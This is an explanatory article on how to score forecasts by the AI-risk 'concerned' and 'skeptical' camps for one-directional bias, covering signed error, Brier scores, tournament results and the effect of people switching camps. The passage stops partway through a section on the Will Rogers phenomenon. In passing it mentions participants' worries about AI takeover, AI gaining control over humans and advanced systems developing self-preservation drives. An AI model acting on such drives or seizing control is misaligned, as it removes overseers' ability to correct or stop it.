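# Scoring the AI-risk camps when their members and views keep changing

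## How forecasts are scored for bias in one direction

Commentators often sort people who make forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) into two camps, based on how dangerous they think it is. The concerned camp thinks that serious harm from AI, up to human extinction, is likely enough to worry about now. The skeptical camp thinks such fears are overdone. Some forecasts from both camps have now come due, so a reader might ask whether the concerned camp has consistently erred toward alarm, or the skeptical camp toward complacency.

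Scoring a camp for bias in one direction requires forecasts, known outcomes and a list of who belongs to which camp. The list is the hardest to get right because people move between the skeptical and concerned camps, sometimes in response to the same events that settle the forecasts. So a camp's record depends on whose forecasts the scorer counts in it.

Published verdicts already conflict. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the forecasts of the "doomer community" have nearly all been wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to advance too slowly. The two verdicts largely cover different things, since Mock's complaint is mostly about politics and the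 course of events, while Todd mostly counted test scores and company revenue.

### Signed error and the Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, the signed error is *p* − *y*, where *p* is the probability a forecaster gives to "yes" and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance has a signed error of −0.7 if it happens and +0.3 if it does not. For a quantity, such as a test score, the signed error is the forecast minus the actual value.

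Forecasts are biased in one direction when their average signed error stays on one side of zero across many questions. A single error can't show this, because any probability between 0% and 100% will be off by some amount. The scorer also has to frame every question so that a higher probability means the same thing, such as faster AI progress. Otherwise the same belief can produce errors of opposite sign, as it would on "Will AI win a gold medal by 2025?" and "Will AI still lack a gold medal in 2025?"

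Accuracy is separate from bias, and forecasters usually measure it with the Brier score. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) defines this as the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. Squaring removes the sign, so you cannot tell from a Brier score alone whether someone's forecasts were too high or too low. The table compares two invented forecasters on the same four questions.

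| Question | Outcome | Forecaster A | A's signed error | Forecaster B | B's signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happened | 20% | −0.8 | 30% | −0.7 |
| 2 | Did not happen | 80% | +0.8 | 30% | +0.3 |
| 3 | Happened | 20% | −0.8 | 30% | −0.7 |
| 4 | Did not happen | 80% | +0.8 | 30% | +0.3 |
| Average signed error | | | 0 | | −0.2 |
| Brier score | | | 0.64 | | 0.29 |

A is a terrible forecaster who leans neither way, while B is much more accurate but leans low. The Brier score equals the square of the average signed error plus the variance of the signed errors. B's score is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, so the lean accounts for only a small part of B's inaccuracy.

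One advantage of the Brier score over the average signed error is that it is a "proper" scoring rule. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that under such a rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really hold. The average signed error gives no such incentive, since someone who knew only that half the events would happen could answer 50% every time and have an average error of zero.

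### Capabilities, harm and catastrophe

A forecast about AI can be too low in at least three ways. It can understate AI capabilities, the harm AI systems cause, or the chance of a catastrophe. An error about capabilities does not imply an error about harm or catastrophe, and most questions that resolve within a few years are about capabilities.

One group's forecasts can be too high on some questions and too low on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes the forecasts of 421 people, most of them recruited through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo human workers at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, so the sample comes close to being a concerned camp. Its median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems,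 was 40%, and the best AI score was 40.7%. The median was about 7 percentage points too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. The forecasters expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

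So this mostly worried group underestimated revenue, overestimated public worry and was roughly right on several tests. It also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which the company did. That rating describes how much a model could help somebody build a weapon, so it can rise without anyone being hurt.

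Detailed scenarios by concerned writers have instead overestimated how fast capabilities would improve. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a rapid run-up to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its authors, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But Todd points out that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

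There is less evidence about forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world, and it favors those who expected little change. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted very fast improvement were right, then asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underrated capabilities, agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on output or employment by now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same split in Kokotajlo's older scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, where the technical claims held up and the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

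Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to score. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical ones put it at 0.12%. Spread evenly over 75 years, a 20% risk comes to about 0.3% a year. The concerned participants would then see about a 98.5% chance of five years passing without catastrophe, and the skeptics about a 99.99% chance, so five such years would fit both views almost equally well.

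### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to connect short-run accuracy with long-run risk beliefs is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either domain experts or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with incentives for accuracy and for persuasive argument. The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether those who forecast the near future well held distinctive views about the far future.

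By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. Four of the outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension), and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

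| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each average is the plain mean of the four figures above it. If those figures are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the average signed error is about −0.90 for the superforecasters and −0.75 for the experts.

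That reading needs some care, because a test score is a number rather than an event that either happens or doesn't. The institute's summary gives the probabilities but not how they were calculated from the participants' answers. If 9.3% is the chance of a MATH score at least as high as the real one, it is low, since an unbiased forecaster would average about 50% over many questions. If it is the chance of a score within some narrow band, a good forecaster might also have given a small number. The size of the error depends on which meaning is correct, but its direction does not, since the institute reports that all three scores came in well above what participants had expected. The four outcomes are also hardly independent tests, because the same advances in language models lie behind all of them.

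Participants were too optimistic about green technology, so the rest of the tournament shows no sign of a general habit of underrating technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. If a scorer pooled AI and climate questions into one measure of technological optimism, the errors would partly cancel.

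The most and least accurate participant groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations in overall accuracy, a gap that was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters who expect little change score better on such questions, just as those who expect rapid progress score better on questions about AI tests where scores are rising fast. The choice of questions can therefore favor one camp.

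The result most relevant to the camps is that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more worried participants were neither better nor worse at near-term forecasting than the less worried ones. Accuracy was measured across all the resolved questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI danger. The result doesn't show whether either camp's forecasts were biased in one direction, because two camps can be equally inaccurate while erring in opposite directions.

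Superforecasters and experts are not the same groups as the skeptics and the concerned, although they overlapped in the 22-person study, where all the concerned participants were domain experts and the skeptics were mainly superforecasters. A domain expert in the tournament might have specialized in nuclear war and held no strong view of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 panel survey that asked when artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work) would arrive, if it came before 2100. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Group medians also hide a wide spread. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected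 AI to score at least 60% on a hard programming test by 2030, although the median forecasts were low. A gap between superforecasters and experts is therefore only indirect evidence about the skeptics and the concerned, however membership in those camps is defined, and dropout can distort it further.

### Scoring only what happened

The four AI outcomes are also limited as evidence of bias in one direction, because all four events happened. When an event happens, *y* is 1 and the signed error is *p* − 1, which can never be above zero. A list of such events can show that forecasters gave them too low a probability, but it cannot show overstatement, however alarmist the forecasters were about events not on the list.

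Suppose somebody gives a 10% chance to each of 100 developments, and ten of them occur. The forecasts matched the overall rate, so the average signed error over all 100 is zero. Over the ten that occurred, it is −0.9. A critic who looked only at those ten would wrongly accuse the forecaster of complacency.

Lerch and colleagues show that the effect can reverse a ranking and favor someone who always predicts calamity, if people check forecasts only after calamities. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know and a part that was pure chance. One forecaster knew the first part and predicted it. An "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. When the researchers kept only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

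The remedy is to choose cases by forecast, not by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts with similar predicted values and averaging the outcomes in each group. If skeptics are unbiased at the 10% level, about a tenth of the events they rated at about 10% should occur. If a third occurred, their forecasts were too low at that level, and if almost none did, they were too high.

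If an existential catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts of it. The recorded errors will therefore nearly always be positive, at +0.20 for somebody who said 20% and +0.0012 for somebody who said 0.12%. The concerned camp will look alarmist in almost every world where anyone can check.

### When the errors change the camps

Even with a fair set of questions, a difference between camps may have little to do with concern or skepticism. It may come from a confound, which is a factor related to both the grouping and the result. Knowledge of AI is a likely confound. If more of the concerned camp work in the field, they may forecast AI test scores better for that reason alone. The date of the forecast is another, since people answering in 2025 had seen models that nobody had seen in 2022. Scorers can address both by comparing experts only with other experts, and forecasts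 only with others from the same month.

Changes of camp are harder to deal with because the errors being scored can cause them. Suppose a skeptic in 2022 gives a 5% chance that an AI will win Olympiad gold by 2025. An AI does, making the signed error −0.95, and the surprised skeptic joins the concerned camp. A scorer who assigns forecasts by current membership then counts that error in the concerned camp's record. The skeptical camp loses one of its worst underestimates and keeps the members who were less surprised. The reverse can happen when a concerned person predicts mass unemployment, sees none, and becomes a skeptic, which moves an overestimate into the skeptical camp's record.

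Comparing only similar forecasters does not fix this. Two skeptics with the same training, forecasting on the same day, can end up in different camps because one gave the gold medal a 5% chance and the other gave it 40%. Sorting them by their final camp therefore partly sorts them by the size of their errors, which brings back the fault that Lerch and colleagues found in sorting by outcomes.

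## What makes a forecaster "concerned" or "skeptical"

A scorer needs a rule for who belongs to the concerned camp before saying that a skeptic has joined it. The four obvious options are to set a threshold on the probability people give to disaster, ask people how they describe themselves, go by their profession or the way a study recruited them, or rely on their public reputation. These rules often put the same person in different camps, and under any of them somebody can change camps without changing their views much.

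The Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk is good for testing such rules because the published results include every participant's forecast at the start and end.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The organizers picked the skeptics from the previous year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where each had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

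The concerned participants were recruited differently. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them, and the organizers then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organizers expected these recruits to give more than a 10% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

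The skeptics had already made low forecasts, while the organizers only expected the concerned to make high ones. The two groups' thresholds also applied to different events and left a gap, so a person who forecast 5% fit neither group.

The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing on an online forum and holding video calls with members of the other group, but their forecasts of existential catastrophe hardly converged.

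| Group | Starting median | Starting range | Final median | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' medians were far apart, but their nearest members were close together. At the start, the most worried skeptic was at 3% and the least worried concerned participant was at 4%. By the end, they were at 2% and 2.4%.

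Judged by these forecasts, five of the 22 people were on the wrong side of their group's recruitment threshold at the start and six at the end.

| Participant | Group | Threshold | Starting forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Concerned | Above 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | Concerned | Above 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | Concerned | Above 10% | 4% | 2.4% |
| 12 | Skeptical | Below 1% | 3% | 2% |
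| 13 | Skeptical | Below 1% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 15 | Skeptical | Below 1% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The three concerned participants in the table never met the threshold. Participants 12 and 13 had met theirs in 2022, and they may not have changed their minds since, because the 2022 question covered only extinction and the 2023 question also covered collapse. Participant 15, a skeptic, was the only person who crossed a threshold during the study. This participant had come to worry about the period when AI systems would be gaining control over humans without yet being clearly superior, and about an AI that felt no connection with people.

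Many of the other changes had little to do with the opposing side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected, and one of them went from 60% to 30%. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. That change lowered the risk of existential catastrophe as the study defined it, but it did not reflect a much more optimistic view of AI.

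Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One of the five had at first overlooked that a collapse beginning before 2100 would count even if extinction came later. Another skeptic raised an estimate at one point because most other people's were higher.

### A threshold on a stated probability

A threshold is the easiest rule to check, but the size of the concerned camp depends on where it is set. At the start of the 2023 study, 13 of the 22 participants gave forecasts above 1%, 10 gave forecasts above 5%, and 8 gave forecasts above 10%.

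Those three counts were the same at the end, which makes the camps look more stable than they were. Thirteen people were still above 1%, but participant 13 had dropped to exactly 1% and participant 15 had risen past it. If the concerned camp had been defined as everyone above 20%, it would have shrunk from eight people to five, because three members went from 25%, 22.9% and 21% to 20%, 17.5% and 18%. A scorer would then record three conversions to skepticism among people who still saw roughly a one-in-five chance of existential catastrophe.

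Whether a forecaster counts as concerned or skeptical depends as much on the event as on the probability they give it. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. With a 10% cutoff, that expert is concerned about catastrophe but not extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, which puts them below a 1% cutoff only on extinction.

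Changing the deadline can bring the camps' forecasts close together. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about severe harm from AI over the next 1,000 years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, so the typical member of either group would be well above a 10% threshold.

Part of that convergence comes from counting more kinds of harm. For the same list of harms before 2100, the median forecasts were 7.6% for the skeptics and 35% for the concerned. The rest comes from the longer period, because the typical skeptic thought severe harm from AI was fairly likely, but mostly after 2100. The skeptics gave a 12% chance of such harm between 2100 and 2200 and 20% for the eight centuries after that, compared with 3% and 1% from the concerned participants for the same periods. These are separate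 medians, so they don't add up to the 1,000-year totals.

A probability threshold also can't classify everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts estimate risk without giving a timeframe, so nobody can tell which side of a "10% by 2100" line they fall on. Others object to giving a number. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, includes two speakers who considered any probability of AI doom invalid because it would rest on unknown mechanisms or on intentions that machines cannot have. These speakers are plainly skeptics, but a threshold can't classify them because they give no probability.

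Forecasters with the same belief may also give different numbers on different forms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys give substantially different results when researchers frame the questions differently. A threshold is therefore most useful when everyone has answered the same question, with the same deadline, at about the same time.

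### Self-description

Asking people which camp they belong to avoids an arbitrary cutoff and lets them weigh things that a single probability leaves out. It would have moved at least one skeptic in the 2023 study to the concerned camp. This participant, given the alias Blake, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2% but wrote "I consider that I'm risk concerned" and attributed the skeptic label to having a far lower estimate than some others. Another skeptic, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A third saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity.

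Classifying forecasters by how they describe themselves puts some people who forecast very low risk in the concerned camp, and can miss people who forecast high risk but don't want to be associated with that camp. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes the online debate as increasingly tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Someone might drop a label because it had become embarrassing or had come to imply support for a ban, but keep the same forecast.

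A forecaster's camp also depends on what the scorer asks. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but a scorer who used only one of the statements could put those experts in either camp.

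### Profession and recruitment

A scorer can often look up a person's profession, and it seldom changes suddenly. That stability is a drawback if the aim is to detect changes of view, because a machine-learning professor who becomes alarmed about AI is still a professor. Profession can also change when views do not, as when a professor joins a safety organization only for a higher salary.

"AI researcher" is an especially poor substitute for either camp. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,260 responses collected in mid-2024. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and when asked for their single biggest worry, only 3% named existential risk. Yet Field cites an earlier survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which roughly 40% of researchers gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The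 samples and questions differed, and a person can think catastrophe fairly likely and still worry most about misinformation. A scorer could call the profession skeptical based on one survey, or call a large part of it concerned based on the other.

AI safety researchers are a better match for the concerned camp. In Field's survey, they averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, so the result is weak evidence about safety researchers elsewhere.

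Superforecasters also aren't always less concerned than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%. On this question, a scorer who labeled superforecasters the skeptical camp would be giving that label to the group with the higher median forecast of harm.

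Recruitment can select for worried people even when nobody intends it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance of AI-caused extinction or permanent disempowerment in the 40–60% range. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, though the event survey also used different wording, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and took place more than two years later.

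The 2023 study still gives one good reason to record people's professional circles. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked questions due to resolve by 2030 by how much, on average, the answer would shift a participant's forecast of catastrophe. For both groups, the top question was whether their own peers would change their minds.

The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament, asked again in 2030, would give at least a 5% chance of AI-caused extinction. If so, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say they had halved their estimates. If so, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would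 stay the same.

These questions were more informative than the others, but learning the answer to one would remove only about 1% of the median skeptic's uncertainty about catastrophe and about 2% of the median concerned participant's. The researchers think participants mostly treated a change among trusted peers as a sign that new evidence had appeared. If that is right, people in the same circle may switch camps at around the same time, so a scorer shouldn't count ten such switches as ten independent judgments.

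### Public reputation

Commentators can often classify people only by reputation, because most public figures have never answered a standard set of forecasting questions. The "doomer community" that Casey Mock criticized, for example, has no membership list. Reputation works well enough for people with extreme views. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

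Classifying forecasters by reputation works badly for people in between, whose reputation may rest on one interview or signature. Reputation also depends on the audience. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would sound relaxed in the Harvard audience and alarmed among AI researchers with a median of 5%. As the typical view shifts, that person can go from "concerned" to "moderate" without saying anything new. Conversely, people who quietly change their views may still be known for the old ones.

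Classifying forecasters by reputation also leaves out nearly everyone the public hasn't heard of. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate the debate, and that their extreme promises and threats don't represent the views of AI researchers. A score based on a camp's famous members may therefore reflect who gets invited to speak.

### Speed, danger and policy

All four rules reduce a person's outlook to one label, but concern about AI combines at least three views that can change separately: how fast AI will improve, how dangerous it will be if it does, and what governments and companies should do about it.

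The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey distinguishes how fast AI progresses from how dangerous it is. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly.

Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures and, for simplicity, thinks progress will be either slow or rapid. If they put the chance of rapid progress at 25%, their overall risk estimate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. If an impressive new model persuades them to raise that chance to 75%, their estimate becomes 8%. They have crossed a 5% threshold without changing their view of how dangerous rapid progress would be.

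People can also agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about the danger. In the 2023 study, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outdo humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed much more about the consequences.

Even within the concerned group, the same event could move estimates in opposite directions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Six of the concerned participants said this would lower their estimate of existential risk and five said it would raise it. Two of them, Vincent and Stella, started at about 30% and 10%, judging by their other answers. Vincent took such growth as a sign of very powerful AI and would go up to 60%. Stella reasoned that people would need to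 have AI under control to get that much growth out of it, and would drop to 1%, becoming close to a skeptic.

The label "concerned" also covers people with different worries. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas, out of 24, in which they were most concerned about harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Random choices would have given each area 12.5%, so the experts agreed somewhat, but no area made the top three for most of them. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise cautions that members within each group in its 2023 study disagreed about which AI dangers were most likely.

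Skeptics also have different reasons, which affect what would change their minds. *Why They Disagree* includes five speakers who thought other catastrophic threats outweighed AI, four who thought fear of doom led to harmful restrictions or drew attention away from real problems, and two who thought the danger was too distant to be urgent. Rapid AI progress would weaken the argument that the danger is distant, but it would do little to persuade someone who mainly objected to the restrictions.

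In Field's survey, the answers fell into two loose clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that they could simply switch off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks were overstated, and they wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation, and they favored more caution. Opinions about danger and policy do tend to go together, so the two-camp picture has some basis.

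Expected speed is less closely related to the other views. Agreement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" had a correlation of 0.33 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its correlation with how soon people wanted AGI was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The statement is an imperfect measure of expected speed because it combines distance with worry, but that should have strengthened its correlation with views of risk.

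Many respondents also held views associated with opposing camps. About 51% wanted developers to build AGI either soon or as fast as possible, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 28% held both views. These shares are uncertain because only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. But many of these experts would count as skeptical if sorted by preferred policy, and as concerned if sorted by whether they think researchers should worry.

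## Four rules for assigning a forecast to a camp

Suppose a scorer has decided how to tell skeptics from concerned people, perhaps by asking everyone the same question every year. Some people will give different answers in different years, so the scorer still has to decide which year's answer counts. There are four simple rules:

- Starting label: all of a person's forecasts count toward the camp they belonged to when the scoring period began. The scoring period runs from the first forecast counted to the last resolution counted.
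- Label at forecast date: each forecast counts toward the camp the person belonged to when making it, so one person's forecasts can be divided between the camps.
- Final label: all of a person's forecasts, even the oldest, count toward the camp they belong to when the scorer adds up the errors.
- Stayers only: a person's forecasts count only if they stayed in one camp for the whole scoring period. The scorer drops every forecast by a switcher, meaning someone who changed camp.

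If nobody changes camps, all four rules give the same result. The starting label and the label at forecast date also agree if everyone makes all their forecasts at the start, as participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did in 2022. The two labels can differ only when the same people forecast again later.

Some people are hard to classify. A skeptic who becomes concerned and then changes back has the same starting and final label but is not a stayer. Somebody who joins the debate halfway through has no starting label, so a scorer who uses starting labels must either leave them out or start scoring them at their first forecast.

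### An example with eight forecasters

The choice of rule can determine which camp looks more biased. In a hypothetical example, four skeptics (S1 to S4) and four concerned people (C1 to C4) forecast AI milestones in two rounds. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person gives every milestone in a round the same probability, and half the milestones in each round occur. A person's average signed error for a round is then their probability minus 50 percentage points.

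S1 and S2 give 10% in round one. The results surprise them, so they join the concerned camp and give 70% in round two. Nobody else changes camp or forecast.

| Forecasters | Starting label | Final label | Round one forecast | Round one error | Round two forecast | Round two error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 | Skeptical | Concerned | 10% | −40 | 70% | +20 |
| S3, S4 | Skeptical | Skeptical | 40% | −10 | 40% | −10 |
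| C1, C2 | Concerned | Concerned | 70% | +20 | 70% | +20 |
| C3, C4 | Concerned | Concerned | 60% | +10 | 60% | +10 |

The four rules give these average errors, in percentage points:

| Rule | Skeptical camp | Concerned camp | Camp that looks more biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting label | −10 | +15 | Concerned |
| Label at forecast date | −20 | +16 | Skeptical |
| Final label | −10 | +7 | Skeptical |
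| Stayers only | −10 | +15 | Concerned |

If each forecast is assigned by the forecaster's label on the date it was made, the skeptical camp has four people in round one and two in round two. Its six errors are −40, −40, −10, −10, −10 and −10, which average −20. The concerned camp has four people in round one and six in round two, and its ten errors average +16. Under final labels, S1 and S2 count as concerned in both rounds, and their early errors of −40 each lower the concerned camp's average to about +7.

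So someone could use the same forecasts and outcomes to call the concerned camp alarmist, by choosing starting labels, or to call the skeptics complacent, by choosing final labels.

In that table the skeptics are always too low and the concerned always too high, but the choice of labels can reverse the direction of a camp's average error. Suppose the scorer averages the errors after round one, when S1 and S2 have just switched camps. The concerned camp's average error is +15 with starting labels but −3 with final labels, because the camp then includes two errors of −40. A scorer could report that concerned people had slightly underestimated AI progress, although nobody who was concerned at the time gave less than 60%. The skeptics' average would improve from −25 to −10.

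The starting-label, forecast-date and final-label rules divide the same 16 errors between the camps in different ways, so the overall average error is +2.5 under all three. Dropping the switchers removes four errors, which raises the overall average to +6.7.

### What a scorer can learn from each rule

Starting labels suit a reader who, for example, trusted the skeptics in 2022 and wants to know how those people have done since. They also prevent a camp from improving its record by losing the members who made the worst mistakes. But the labels go out of date. In the example, the starting skeptics' average of −10 combines −25 from round one, when all four were skeptics, with +5 from round two, when two of them no longer were. A reader who took −10 as the typical error of a skeptical forecast would greatly underestimate the error in round one.

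This problem grows with the length of the scoring period. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's next group of questions will resolve in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Labels from 2022 are right for scoring those 2022 forecasts, but could be quite wrong for forecasts that the same people make in 2029.

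The most direct way to find out whether skeptics' forecasts were too low is to assign each forecast to the camp its forecaster belonged to on the forecast date. S1 was a skeptic when giving 10% and a concerned person when giving 70%, so this rule counts only the 10% as a skeptic's forecast. It requires a dated record of everyone's camp.

It can also mislead when the camps' forecasts come from different dates. In the example, four of the skeptics' six errors come from round one, but six of the concerned camp's ten come from round two. If one round had harder questions, the camp with a larger share of its forecasts in that round would look worse. Reporting the rounds separately avoids this. The averages are −25 for the skeptics and +15 for the concerned in round one, and −10 and about +17 in round two. The scorer also has to decide how to weight people who forecast often. Averaging each person's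 errors within a camp, and then averaging across people, would give −25 for the skeptics and +17 for the concerned.

If the scorer uses the forecasts themselves to decide who is a skeptic, putting low forecasts in one camp and high ones in the other, the skeptics' average signed error will be lower almost by definition. The gap between the camps is therefore not evidence that either is biased. The test for bias is how far each camp's average error is from zero.

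Final labels can be useful to someone choosing whom to listen to now. If S1 and S2 are prominent members of today's concerned camp, their earlier forecasts of 10% are a relevant part of their record. But the camp's score does not measure how accurate concern about AI has been. Its error falls from +15 to +7 because people whose earlier forecasts were far too low have joined it, while the forecasts of its original members are as high as before.

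Counting only stayers shows how people with settled views have done. This may suit a reader interested in a camp's most committed members, but those members' record can be a poor guide to how everyone who once shared their view has done. In the example, the stayers' averages match those under starting labels only by coincidence, because the switchers, S1 and S2, each had errors of −40 and +20, which average −10, the same as S3's and S4's. After round one alone, dropping the switchers changes the skeptics' average from −25 to −10. It also cuts the number of skeptics from four to two, so the result depends more on each remaining person.

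### The Will Rogers phenomenon

S1 and S2 changed both their camp and their forecasts. But a camp's average can also shift when somebody changes camp and nobody changes their forecast. Statisticians call one version of this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the entertainer that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Both averages would rise if the migrants were below Oklahoma's average but above California's.

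The medical source is *The Will Rogers phenomenon* (1985), a study of lung cancer survival by Feinstein and colleagues. They compared patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The later patients were more likely to survive six months, overall and within each of the three main stages, which looked like medical progress.

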